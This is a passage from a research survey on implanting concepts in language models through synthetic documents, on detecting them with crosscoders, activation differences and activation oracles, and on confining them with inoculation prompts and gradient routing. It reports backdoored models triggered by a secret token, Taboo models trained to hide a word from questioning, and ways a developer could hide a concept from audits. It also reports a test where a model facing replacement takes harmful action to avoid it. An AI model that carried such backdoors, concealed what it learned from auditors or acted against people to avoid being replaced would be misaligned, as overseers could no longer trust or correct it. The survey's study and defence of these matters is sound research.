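No gold standard exists for deciding which division into features is right, so Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a substitute when judging a dictionary. Other common scores can mislead too. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random initialization scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. They also grade claims about features by strength, and the strongest claims require intervening on the feature and measuring what changes. For an implanted claim, the researcher knows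 what the model was taught and can check whether a unit produces it, but this doesn't settle whether the model represents the claim as one feature or several.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder compares two models by training one dictionary on both. For the same text, let a be the original model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder computes a single set of unit strengths z from the pair, then reconstructs each activation with its own directions:

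â = D_base z,  b̂ = D_ft z

Each unit therefore has two directions, one in D_base and one in D_ft. The relative length of its fine-tuned direction,

R = ‖d_ft‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

is about 0.5 if the two models use the unit equally. A unit with lengths of 0.1 in the original and 0.9 in the fine-tuned model has R = 0.9, which marks it as a likely product of the fine-tuning.

This works poorly when the fine-tuning was narrow. A crosscoder can use only a limited number of units at a time, and it lowers its loss most by using them for features that are common in both models. Suppose, for illustration, that representing a shared feature reduces the error by 5, while representing the cake claim's small shift reduces it by 0.2. The crosscoder will nearly always represent the shared feature, even though the researcher wants to find the shift.

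Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues introduced in March 2026, changes this competition. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for features the models share and the rest for differences, and it adds a second loss:

L_Δ = ‖(b − a) − (D_ft − D_base) z_Δ‖²

Here z_Δ contains only the strengths of the difference units, with all the shared units set to zero. The shared units can no longer reduce this part of the loss, so the dictionary has to represent the small shift with the difference units.

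The training data also makes the shift larger. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models over all the resulting text. The two sets of activations should differ most where the fine-tuned model's answers reflect what it learned. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

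The researchers tested ten fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights. For each model, they chose the three difference units with the most unequal lengths, steered with them, and read the texts that activated them most. They counted a success when both checks confirmed a unit's role. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier crosscoder that also reserves shared units succeeded on six, and two simpler versions succeeded on about four each.

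In the cake model, one unit accounted for most of the effect. The texts that activated it most contained words such as "cake", "butter", "freezing" and "450". Adding its direction to the activations made the model talk about baking in reply to unrelated prompts. When the researchers added the same direction to the original model, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, a claim it normally denied. The original model's later layers could apparently already turn this direction into the false claim, although the model had never learned that claim.

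To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every difference unit had a relative length within 0.01 of 0.5, so the method showed no difference between the copies.

This is the best evidence here that researchers can locate an implanted claim, but by default the training mix includes the model's own fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have. The researchers report that leaving this data out didn't change the results qualitatively. Producing a claim is also easier than removing it. In the misaligned models, subtracting the direction reduced bad behaviour less than adding it to the original model increased it. A developer who wants to remove the cake claim would need to subtract the direction from the trained model, repeat the tests of belief depth, and check that the model can still bake bread.

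### Comparing activations on unrelated text

An auditor can identify what many fine-tuned models were trained on without using a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted each model's activations before fine-tuning from those after it, using unrelated text, and found strong traces of the training subject. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on false facts in synthetic documents, six on harmful advice, and six on Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The remaining model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

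The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text through each model and its original, and took the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position j they computed

δⱼ = average of (h_ft,ⱼ − h_base,ⱼ)

Averaging over so many samples removes almost everything specific to a particular text, leaving a constant shift that the fine-tuned model applies regardless of the input.

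One of their two main ways of interpreting this shift was Patchscope, which uses a prompt of repeated words, such as "cat → cat, hello → hello", ending with a placeholder. The researchers insert a scaled copy of δ at the last token and read the model's next-token prediction. Because the prompt leads the model to repeat whatever it has just processed, the prediction expresses the vector as a word. The top predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful" for a model trained on text about cake, and "stocks", "investments" and "options" for one trained on risky financial advice. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens related to the training subject.

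The other way is to steer the fine-tuned model with δ as it generates text. The researchers looked for the largest multiple of δ that still produced coherent text. When asked for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cake model began a text called "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Across the models, steered text closely resembled the training data.

To measure how useful this was, the researchers gave an agent based on GPT-5 the Patchscope results and steered answers, and asked it to work out what each model had learned. It could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents had no access to the differences but could send up to 50 prompts. A grading model scored each agent's description from 1 to 5. For false facts, a score of 2 required the right topic, and higher scores required particular facts.

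| Agent | Broad aim (score of 2 or more) | Specific details (score of 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| With differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Without differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the differences therefore identified the broad aim more than twice as often, and the details about 30 times as often. The second ratio depends on a very low baseline, and would halve if the baseline were 2%. The 30% rate is more informative, and it means the agent missed the details for most models even with the differences. The method is excellent for detection but much weaker for recovering details. For example, one description of a cake model covered technical culinary instruction, scientific cooking terms and "thermal techniques", but earned only a 3.

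An auditor may not have the exact model that fine-tuning started from. Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison for ten of the false-fact models using the base model from before chat training, so the difference also included all the changes from post-training. The agent did about as well as before.

#### Where the trace comes from

The shift probably comes from the same habit that seems to cause leakage, which is expecting the training subject everywhere. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the shift and measuring the loss. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the original model's:

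h̃ = h_ft + P(h_base − h_ft),  P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

If δ points along the first coordinate, h_ft = (5, 2) and h_base = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). The first number comes from the original model's h_base, and the second from h_ft.

Replacing activations along the direction of the shift made three small models worse at predicting the synthetic documents, so the shift was helping there. On ordinary web text, the same replacement improved the predictions of the Llama and Qwen models. A shift that helps only on the training data is a form of overfitting. The replacement made Gemma's predictions on web text worse, but replacing activations along other directions did similar harm, so that result is unclear.

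If the trace is a form of overfitting, more varied data should remove it, and it mostly does. The researchers mixed 40,000 synthetic documents with increasing amounts of web text. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. With twice as much web text as synthetic text, steering revealed almost nothing, although some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

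Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe already uses equal amounts of synthetic and web text. The method's best results therefore apply to models trained less carefully, and a developer who wanted to hide a concept could easily defeat it. The researchers also found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, which uses a very broad mixture of data. They warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy test cases for interpretability tools. This warning also applies to Delta-Crosscoder, because its ten models came from the same families.

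### Asking the model

Questioning the model requires no access to its weights. When Slocum and colleagues asked models about their recent fine-tuning, one answered with a vague list of areas where mistakes are common, but its example from medicine was Relyvrio, the drug in its implanted claim. Mixing in web text made such answers less common, and adding the masked marker almost eliminated them. A single question often failed, but a second model that didn't know the topic could often help the first identify it in a four-turn conversation.

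The most revealing question was about surprising or unconventional beliefs. An auditor can ask it without knowing anything about the training, but it probably works because the model that wrote the training documents so often called the facts surprising. Slocum and colleagues advise anyone building models for auditing exercises to prevent this. A claim would probably not come up if the documents treated it as routine.

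Self-report also fails when training teaches a model to withhold the answer. The Taboo models, for example, have learned never to output their secret word, so their denials are not evidence of what their activations contain.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by fine-tuning a copy of a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its input. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether the text had a positive sentiment. After an early layer, software adds an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

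h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can handle activations of any size. It learned from about a million examples of describing hidden instructions, classifying text and predicting the words before or after an activation. Training took about 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B. None of the examples came from a fine-tuned model, so finding what fine-tuning taught a model tests whether the oracle generalises.

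On 20 Taboo models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models trained on equal parts harmful advice and chat, it averaged 2 out of 5, which means identifying the subject of the training, such as risky finance. The activation-difference method averaged the same. Mixing in other data evidently doesn't always prevent detection, but the details remain hard to recover.

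The results on newly taught facts were poorer. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the tastes and backgrounds of 100 invented people, then gave the oracle the models' activations from a sentence containing only a name. The oracles for open models gave the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. An oracle also answers when it has little evidence, because its training didn't teach it to express doubt, so an auditor should treat the answer as a guess and test it by other means.

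In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on the very model it will inspect made it less accurate, though this ought to help. They tested oracles on Taboo models trained on five secret words. In the clearest case, where the models were trained only on Taboo data and would give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for those trained on a model with the same word.

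A linear probe could still read the word from the activations of the oracle that failed to output it, and the failure appeared in the later steps that turn activations into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it appeared in every training example and so didn't help tell them apart. The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret. Even so, an auditor should use an oracle trained on the original model, and should not treat the oracle's failure to name a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

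### Are well-integrated concepts harder to find?

The success of activation differences seems to suggest that a concept is easy to find when the model has learned it badly, as a fixed habit, and is no longer visible once training integrates it properly. The mixing experiments give this some support. In the Qwen and Gemma models, mixing in web text removed most of the trace but only a little of the belief. Slocum and colleagues also found, with 8,000 synthetic documents per claim, that adding more web text weakened the trace and preserved the belief. When they reduced the number of synthetic documents instead, both declined.

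But these experiments changed how constantly the model represents the subject, which is different from how well it has integrated the claim. In a small Llama model, a little web text removed the trace and also weakened the belief, so a missing trace doesn't imply that the model has learned the claim deeply. Models that had learned about the invented people answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance when the same facts came as yes-or-no questions. The oracles found this knowledge hard to read even though it was poorly integrated.

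The probe results described earlier fit the idea better. The implanted claims that most resembled real knowledge were the plausible ones, which were also the most firmly implanted. But plausibility could explain both findings, because plausible claims conflict with less of what the model has already learned.

It may matter more whether the concept is active in the text the auditor examines. Bersia and Gaintseva compared the activations of Taboo models with those of the original model. The secret word stood out most when a cooperative model was giving a hint, and much less when the request was unrelated. Ordinary knowledge presumably works this way too, so that a model's activations on a tennis report would not contain the boiling point of water. If what a model learns about baking at 450°F depends on context in the same way, an auditor will find it only by examining text about baking, and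 so has to guess the subject first.

A direct test of whether deeper learning hides a concept would keep the amount of web text constant and vary the diversity of the synthetic documents, which affects how widely a model applies a claim. Researchers could then try to detect, recover and localise the concept in each model. If deeper learning does hide it, the models trained on the most varied documents should be the hardest to audit, even when the auditor already suspects that the subject is cake.

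## Controlling where and how strongly a concept shows

Developers who teach a model a concept can choose the data and restrict the training so that the concept stays where they want it, whereas an auditor has to search for a concept that someone else put there.

Suppose a developer teaches the 450°F claim to an assistant for a chain of bakeries. Confinement means the assistant uses the claim for recipes but doesn't bring it up when a customer asks about opening hours. Strength is whether the assistant treats 450°F as a firm rule or as one common setting among several. Revision would mean changing the figure to 440°F next year, and removal would mean returning the model to its earlier state.

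A prompt allows all four, since it is only text. Ordinary training on documents gives rough control over confinement and strength, because using fewer documents weakens the belief and reduces unwanted mentions. To revise the claim, the developer must write a new corpus and train again.

Removal is exact in one case. A developer who has kept a LoRA adapter separate can subtract it, or scale it by a factor s:

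W = W₀ + sBA

Setting s = 0 gives the original model, and s = 1 gives the taught one. Setting s = 0.5 won't necessarily make the belief half as strong, because the network's output isn't proportional to its weights. Subtracting the adapter also removes everything else it learned. If the developer has since trained the other weights with the adapter in place, subtracting it leaves a model that nobody has tested.

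### Keeping a claim out of unrelated answers

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakens the model's tendency, described earlier, to predict the claim everywhere. When Slocum and colleagues added one web document for every synthetic one, their models mentioned the claim less, especially in answers to distantly related questions.

Putting a masked marker in front of each synthetic document reduced mentions further. In an equal mixture without markers, half the documents are about the claim. With markers, the marked documents are exactly the ones about the claim, so the model can predict the topic from the marker, and the training data gives no reason to predict it elsewhere. Masking keeps the model from learning to write the marker itself, which could set off the topic in the middle of a conversation.

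The model still believes the claim when no marker is present, probably because the marker indicates the topic but not the temperature. The model still has to learn to predict 450 after "bake the cake at", and it uses many of the same weights when it answers a question about cakes. Belief can still come to depend on the marker, as it did on the tag in the prompt when Sutradhar and Roger trained at their lowest learning rate.

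Slocum and colleagues also tried masking more of the text. Depending on the version, they masked a summary of the document, its first third, or an invented request that the document answered, such as a request for an article on the history of cubic gravity. Several of these versions weakened the belief, while the short marker gave a good balance between strong belief and few mentions. Training on chats with the user's side masked, mixed with an equal number of ordinary chats, could also work well.

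Both parts of the standard recipe matter. Without the web text, models mentioned the claim more often. Including the marker in the loss weakened belief, mostly on questions about consequences and in side-by-side comparisons with the true version, though it isn't clear why.

Another option is to penalize the model for drifting from its original version. The penalty works like the KL replay loss described earlier, with a coefficient λ that sets its weight relative to the loss on the new documents. Slocum and colleagues tested it on a small Qwen model, applying it only to the web documents. At very large coefficients, between 100 and 1,000, it reduced mentions and weakened belief only slightly, but the masked marker worked better.

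These coefficients are large because the KL divergence they multiply can be very small. In the invented example from earlier, training raised the probability of "Relyvrio" in an answer about careers from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The KL divergence of the trained model from the original at that position is only about 0.0006, whereas the ordinary loss on a token of web text might be 2 or 3. A penalty with a coefficient of 1 would therefore make almost no difference, while a coefficient of 1,000 raises the penalty to 0.6.

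Adding more web text might reduce mentions further, as it reduced the trace in the activations, but each extra document increases the compute needed for training.

### Making an unwanted trait unsurprising

Sometimes training data teaches two things and the developer wants only one. Inoculation prompting, introduced earlier as a defence against the effects of reward hacking, addresses this by naming the unwanted trait in the training prompt.

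In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to school mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and showed them in unrelated conversations. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" at the top of every training example and tested the model without that prompt, it answered in English, often in capitals. When they used a prompt about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary type.

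As with the instruction to pretend, the likely reason is that the prompt already makes the Spanish probable, so training barely changes the weights to produce it. Nothing in the prompt makes the capitals probable, so the model has to learn them.

The inoculation prompt can also be added to only part of the training data. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, a model trained without the prompt answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the prompt to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

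Tan and colleagues then applied the method to emergent misalignment. The single prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment from three training sets: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless but eccentric tastes, such as liking solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in each set. The effect depends heavily on the prompt's content. One prompt about writing code closely resembled a successful prompt but didn't mention the errors in the code, and it had no such effect.

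In another test, a model learned to write insecure code only when a secret trigger appeared in the user's message, and its answers to other questions became misaligned when the trigger was present. A prompt that described an assistant as malicious only when the message contained "an unusual token" largely prevented the misalignment. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger or which examples contained it. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

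Developers can use one taught concept to control another. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". They then trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish under one of these prompts. "You are Bob" held back the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although the name had no link to Spanish before the first stage. "You are Alice" was less effective at holding back the capitals, so a developer can't assume that every taught association will be strong enough.

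Inoculation confines a trait without removing it. Models inoculated against emergent misalignment still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions, and some later prompts could bring the behaviour out, including one that only described the model as a writer of code. Inoculating against one trait can also affect another. The Spanish prompt made GPT-4.1, but not Qwen, less consistent in its use of capitals. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, but in Jose and Stastny's work inoculation also prevented misalignment from spreading during reinforcement learning.

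### Acting on activations during training

A developer who knows the direction of an unwanted trait can block it inside the model instead of describing it in a prompt. Tan and colleagues name two such methods, preventative steering (Chen et al., 2025) and concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025).

Preventative steering starts with a persona vector, a direction for a character trait such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, describes how researchers get one from nothing more than a description of the trait. They collect activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, then subtract the averages:

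v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it)

Steering usually subtracts a multiple of the vector while the finished model runs, which suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds a multiple during fine-tuning and stops when training ends. Suppose matching the training answers requires a reading of 5 along v and the model's own reading is 0. If the software adds the 5, the weights don't have to change to produce it, and the reading returns to 0 when the software stops adding it. The added vector works like an inoculation prompt in that it accounts for the trait during training, so the weights don't have to learn it.

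Concept ablation takes the direction away. With v scaled to length 1, every activation h becomes

h′ = h − (v·h)v

throughout fine-tuning. A weight change that writes along v has no effect on later layers, so it can't lower the loss, and training has to fit the data in some other way. For h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), whatever the first number was. The experiment described earlier that prevented broad misalignment by removing persona directions used this kind of intervention.

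Both methods need a direction before training begins. Finding one is realistic for traits the model already represents, such as malice or flattery. It is harder for a new factual claim, because the direction may not exist until training creates it. A developer could therefore use these methods more easily to prevent a side effect of training on the cake documents, such as a tendency to treat invented things as real, than to control the belief about cakes.

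### Choosing which weights learn

Gradient routing decides in advance which part of a network will learn from which text. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a mask on the learning signal. If a is the output of a layer and m is a mask of ones and zeros for the current text, the layer passes on

x = m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but lets no gradient through. The prediction is the same for any mask, because x always equals a. When the optimiser works backwards from the loss, however, the signal reaches only the parts where m is 1.

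The researchers pretrained a model with 303 million weights and, whenever the next token was "California", blocked the gradient in layers 6 to 18 for all but the first number of the activation vector. After training, that number was most closely associated with "California", followed by related words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not restricted the gradient for those words. Adding a value to this one number made the model write about California, whereas a steering vector normally has to specify thousands of numbers to do this.

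Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related words absorption. They suggest that routing a little of the text creates useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features then help predict other text on the same subject, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn. Labeling only part of a subject may therefore be enough to collect the whole subject in one place.

Routing a concept to chosen neurons during training makes it possible to remove the concept later by deleting those neurons. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on children's stories and wanted it to forget the one-fifth of stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed the forest stories there and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed more of what the model had learned about forests than training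 a new model without the labelled stories did. But the model also got worse at other stories, in proportion to how much text the researchers had routed.

In a model with 700 million weights, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small region and deleted it. They then trained the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. Its loss ended 0.182 higher than before the deletion on biological text with possible weapons uses, and 0.032 higher on general educational text. The gap remained when they excluded the 20 words. The probability the model gave the average token fell by about 17% on the biological text and about 3% on the general text. The deletion mainly affected biological text, but the model kept much of its ability to predict it.

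The main drawback for teaching a concept is that a developer has to choose the region and the text before training. The researchers trained these language models with routing from the start, and the results depended heavily on their choice of text, region and mask. The method also can't separate knowledge that two subjects share, so a model that retains everything needed for baking bread will also retain some information about hot ovens.

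### Teaching the concept as a new word

A developer can teach a model a new word without changing its existing weights. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) add a token to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector that represents the token when the model reads it. Each training example pairs a question with an answer that has the desired quality. The question ends in a request such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.

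This confines the concept to conversations that contain the new word, because in any other conversation the model computes exactly what it computed before. Deleting the word's embedding removes the concept completely, and retraining that one vector revises it.

The researchers taught Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT seven qualities, including brevity, flattery and deliberately wrong answers, with 2,100 training examples for each. They scored each word by

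share of the gap closed = (x − base) / (target − base)

where x is the model's score with the word, base is its score without it, and target is the score of the training examples. Normal answers averaged 787 words and the short training examples 90. The word for brevity closed 105% of this gap, so its answers averaged about 55 words. Across the seven qualities, the average was 92%. The exception was long answers, at 36%. Putting ten training examples in the prompt worked far less well with this model, although it worked well with the much stronger Gemini-2.5-Pro.

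Developers can also negate the words or combine them, for example to request an answer that is both flattering and one sentence long. In a harder test, Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, which meant "short", "full of numbers" and "more probable according to a Gemini model". The table compares these words with prompts containing five examples. For the combination, the score is the harmonic mean of the three success rates.

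| Request | Examples in the prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Full of numbers | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| More probable to Gemini | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The new words were therefore most useful for the quality that was hardest to convey by example. For brevity, the examples were better.

A model can be asked to define a new word it has been taught, unlike most concepts taught by training. Gemma defined the word for wrong answers as a lack of complete or meaningful answers, although it had never been given a definition. To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into prompts in place of the word. Summaries of the model's descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. Some descriptions worked even though they made no sense to a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for its word for single-sentence answers, and asking for "a lack answer" cut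 its replies from an average of 43 sentences to 16.

All these concepts are ways of answering that the frozen model could already produce. Whether one vector could hold a new fact and its consequences is a separate question. Even if it could, the model would use 450°F in its oven code only when the prompt included the word, so gaining this precision means losing the generality that belief depth requires.

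### Explaining values before demonstrating them

When teaching values, a developer also has to control which lesson the model learns from its examples. An assistant that says it prefers cream cheese to Brie might be showing a preference for affordable things, for American things, or only for certain cheeses. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) use documents to establish the intended lesson before the model sees the examples.

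A Model Spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave. Li and colleagues wrote two for the cheese example, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on synthetic documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred affordable items in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

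They also tried the method on a more serious problem. In their test, a model in charge of a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent this. The spec explained why a fear of termination can distort judgement and encouraged calm about impermanence, partly with ideas from Buddhism. The table shows how often two models chose the harmful action.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
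|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations were simple one-turn conversations, so what the models learned carried over to a very different situation. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this result. Models trained first on 41 million tokens of documents needed between 10 and 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach comparable behaviour.

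The advantage may not last in heavily trained models. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents, although both versions scored so close to zero that the test could hardly distinguish them. Baines and colleagues describe related work in which documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist active pressure.

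The content of the spec also affected precision. Some models trained on rules alone reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action, which Qwen2.5-32B did in 20% of cases. Adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, reduced it to 12%. The model seems to learn a rule's purpose from the explanation, which makes the rule harder to misuse.

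### Predicting what else a value will change

Teaching one value can still change others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, 2026) cite work in which training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories. In October 2026, they reported a large attempt to predict such effects before training.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate models on 49 of them, using four base models and two training methods. They tested each model on scenarios where two values recommend different actions. If a is a base model's rate of acting on some value and a′ is its rate after training on another, the effect is

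G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the rate rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.5, because training has closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar two values looked beforehand. Similarity between written descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between activations, collected while a model acted for or against each value, reached 0.45, compared with a maximum of 0.89 for any symmetric measure of similarity. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking, so activation similarity can suggest which side effects to test for first but can't replace the tests.

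The same measure also partly predicted how firmly a model kept to its values. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted a reply in the model's name that violated those values and checked whether the model still kept to them. Models whose six values had more similar activations did so more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity of descriptions again predicted little. A coherent set of values may be harder to dislodge, though the study doesn't show whether coherence also makes any one value harder to revise.

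### Comparing the methods

The table compares the main ways of giving a model a concept. Depth means belief depth, and precision means how well a developer can confine the concept and get the intended effect. "Not compared" means these studies did not test the method directly against another in the table. The reversibility column is inferred from how each method works, not from experiments on undoing its effects.

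| Method | Depth | Reversibility | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Widely used in related tasks, but often collapses when challenged | Complete: delete the text | Good for simple styles, poor for the subtlest one tested |
| Activation steering | Not compared | Complete: stop adding the vector | Not compared |
| Direct editing | Shallow for whole stories | Exact if the developer kept the original weights | Not compared |
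| Neologism learning | Not compared | Complete: delete the word | No effect without the word, and better than examples for the subtlest style |
| SFT on chats | Close to documents when the loss includes the user's side, weaker otherwise | Exact only for a separate adapter with no later training | Few stray mentions when mixed with ordinary chats |
| Document training | Deepest, except for egregious claims | Exact only for a separate adapter with no later training | Many stray mentions without web text and a masked marker, fewer with them |

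## What changes as the corpus and the model grow

Of the methods just compared, document training produced the deepest concepts but gave developers little precision by default. Developers can scale up this training by writing more documents about the concept, training the model on more text about everything else, or using a model with more weights. These changes have different effects. Only adding documents about the concept fits at all well with the expectation that scale makes concepts deeper and more durable but harder to control precisely.

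### More documents about the concept

Slocum and colleagues tried 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. Belief emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and by then it was already high for plausible claims on direct questions. With more documents, belief in egregious claims kept rising, and so did scores on the side-by-side comparison of the true and false versions.

More documents deepen a belief, but for a plausible claim, most of the benefit on ordinary questions comes from the first 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 for their single-fact models.

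Stray mentions also increase with the number of documents, and the cut from 40,000 to 8,000 described earlier reduced both mentions and belief. Belief is still forming at 8,000 documents, so both would be expected to be lower there, and the result doesn't establish that depth and control trade off at a fixed rate. It would be more useful to compare 10,000 and 40,000 documents for a plausible claim, to see whether the last 30,000 increase stray mentions without strengthening belief.

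The number of synthetic documents is also a separate variable from their share of the training text. When Slocum and colleagues added web text to 8,000 synthetic documents in a small model, the claim's trace in the activations weakened but belief held up. The extra text requires more computation, but a developer can offset this by using fewer synthetic documents. For example, training on 8,000 synthetic documents and 72,000 web documents would take as much computation as the standard recipe, and the claim would make up a tenth of the text instead of half. A developer can therefore avoid at least some of the leakage without giving up depth.

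It is less clear whether more documents make a concept last longer. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, models trained on 11 times as much text about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action only 2 percentage points less often after post-training. The timing of the text also differed, so the effect of quantity alone could be larger or smaller.

### How much a model can store

Adding other text dilutes the concept, and it is possible to add too much because a model can store only a limited amount. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated this limit by training models with 1 million to 500 million weights on up to 10 million invented biographies. They calculated how many bits a model must have stored to predict the names and attributes as well as it did. With enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded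 2.3.

The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit. An exposure is any passage that states the fact, in whatever wording. Later work cited in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the capacity at closer to 3.6 bits.

Each biography gives a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and a pronoun. (It also gives the city where the person works, but that follows from the employer.) The invented world has 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so one person's attributes contain

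log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 100 million weights can store 200 million bits, enough for the attributes of about 4.2 million people if their names take no space. A model with 7 billion weights can store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

A single taught claim needs little capacity by comparison. If 450°F is one of 16 plausible oven settings, it takes 4 bits. Suppose the whole universe context contains 100 details of 10 bits each (invented figures). Those 1,000 bits would fill the capacity of 500 weights, so a model with 70 billion weights could hold 140 million such contexts. A model therefore almost never fails to learn one concept for lack of capacity. A small model may still fail to learn a set of facts that would fit, because it can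 lower its loss more by using the same capacity for other text.

### Thresholds in mixed data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues showed in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) that this failure can be abrupt. They mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and trained open Pythia models on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checking whether it completed the sentence correctly.

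A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up a quarter of the training text or less. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share passed 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, still had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share but reached 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

Longer training helped little below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but the model's accuracy stayed near zero.

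Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a well-trained model to someone packing a knapsack. Each bit of capacity goes where it lowers the average loss most, and a bit used to store a fact lowers that loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bit lowers the loss by 8 units if used for biographies and by 10 if used for web text. All the capacity then goes to web text. If the biographies become 30% more frequent, a bit used for them lowers the loss by 10.4 units, and the model starts to store them. This modest change in the mixture takes the model from learning almost nothing from the biographies to learning a great deal.

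Allen-Zhu and Li found a less absolute version of the same effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk with no useful knowledge, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without the junk. Raising exposures to 1,000 reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to 1.3. Repetition prevented most of the loss in this experiment but not in the one by Gu and colleagues, probably because junk contains little worth storing, while a small model can always use more capacity to get better at predicting real web text.

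#### Keeping a diluted concept above the threshold

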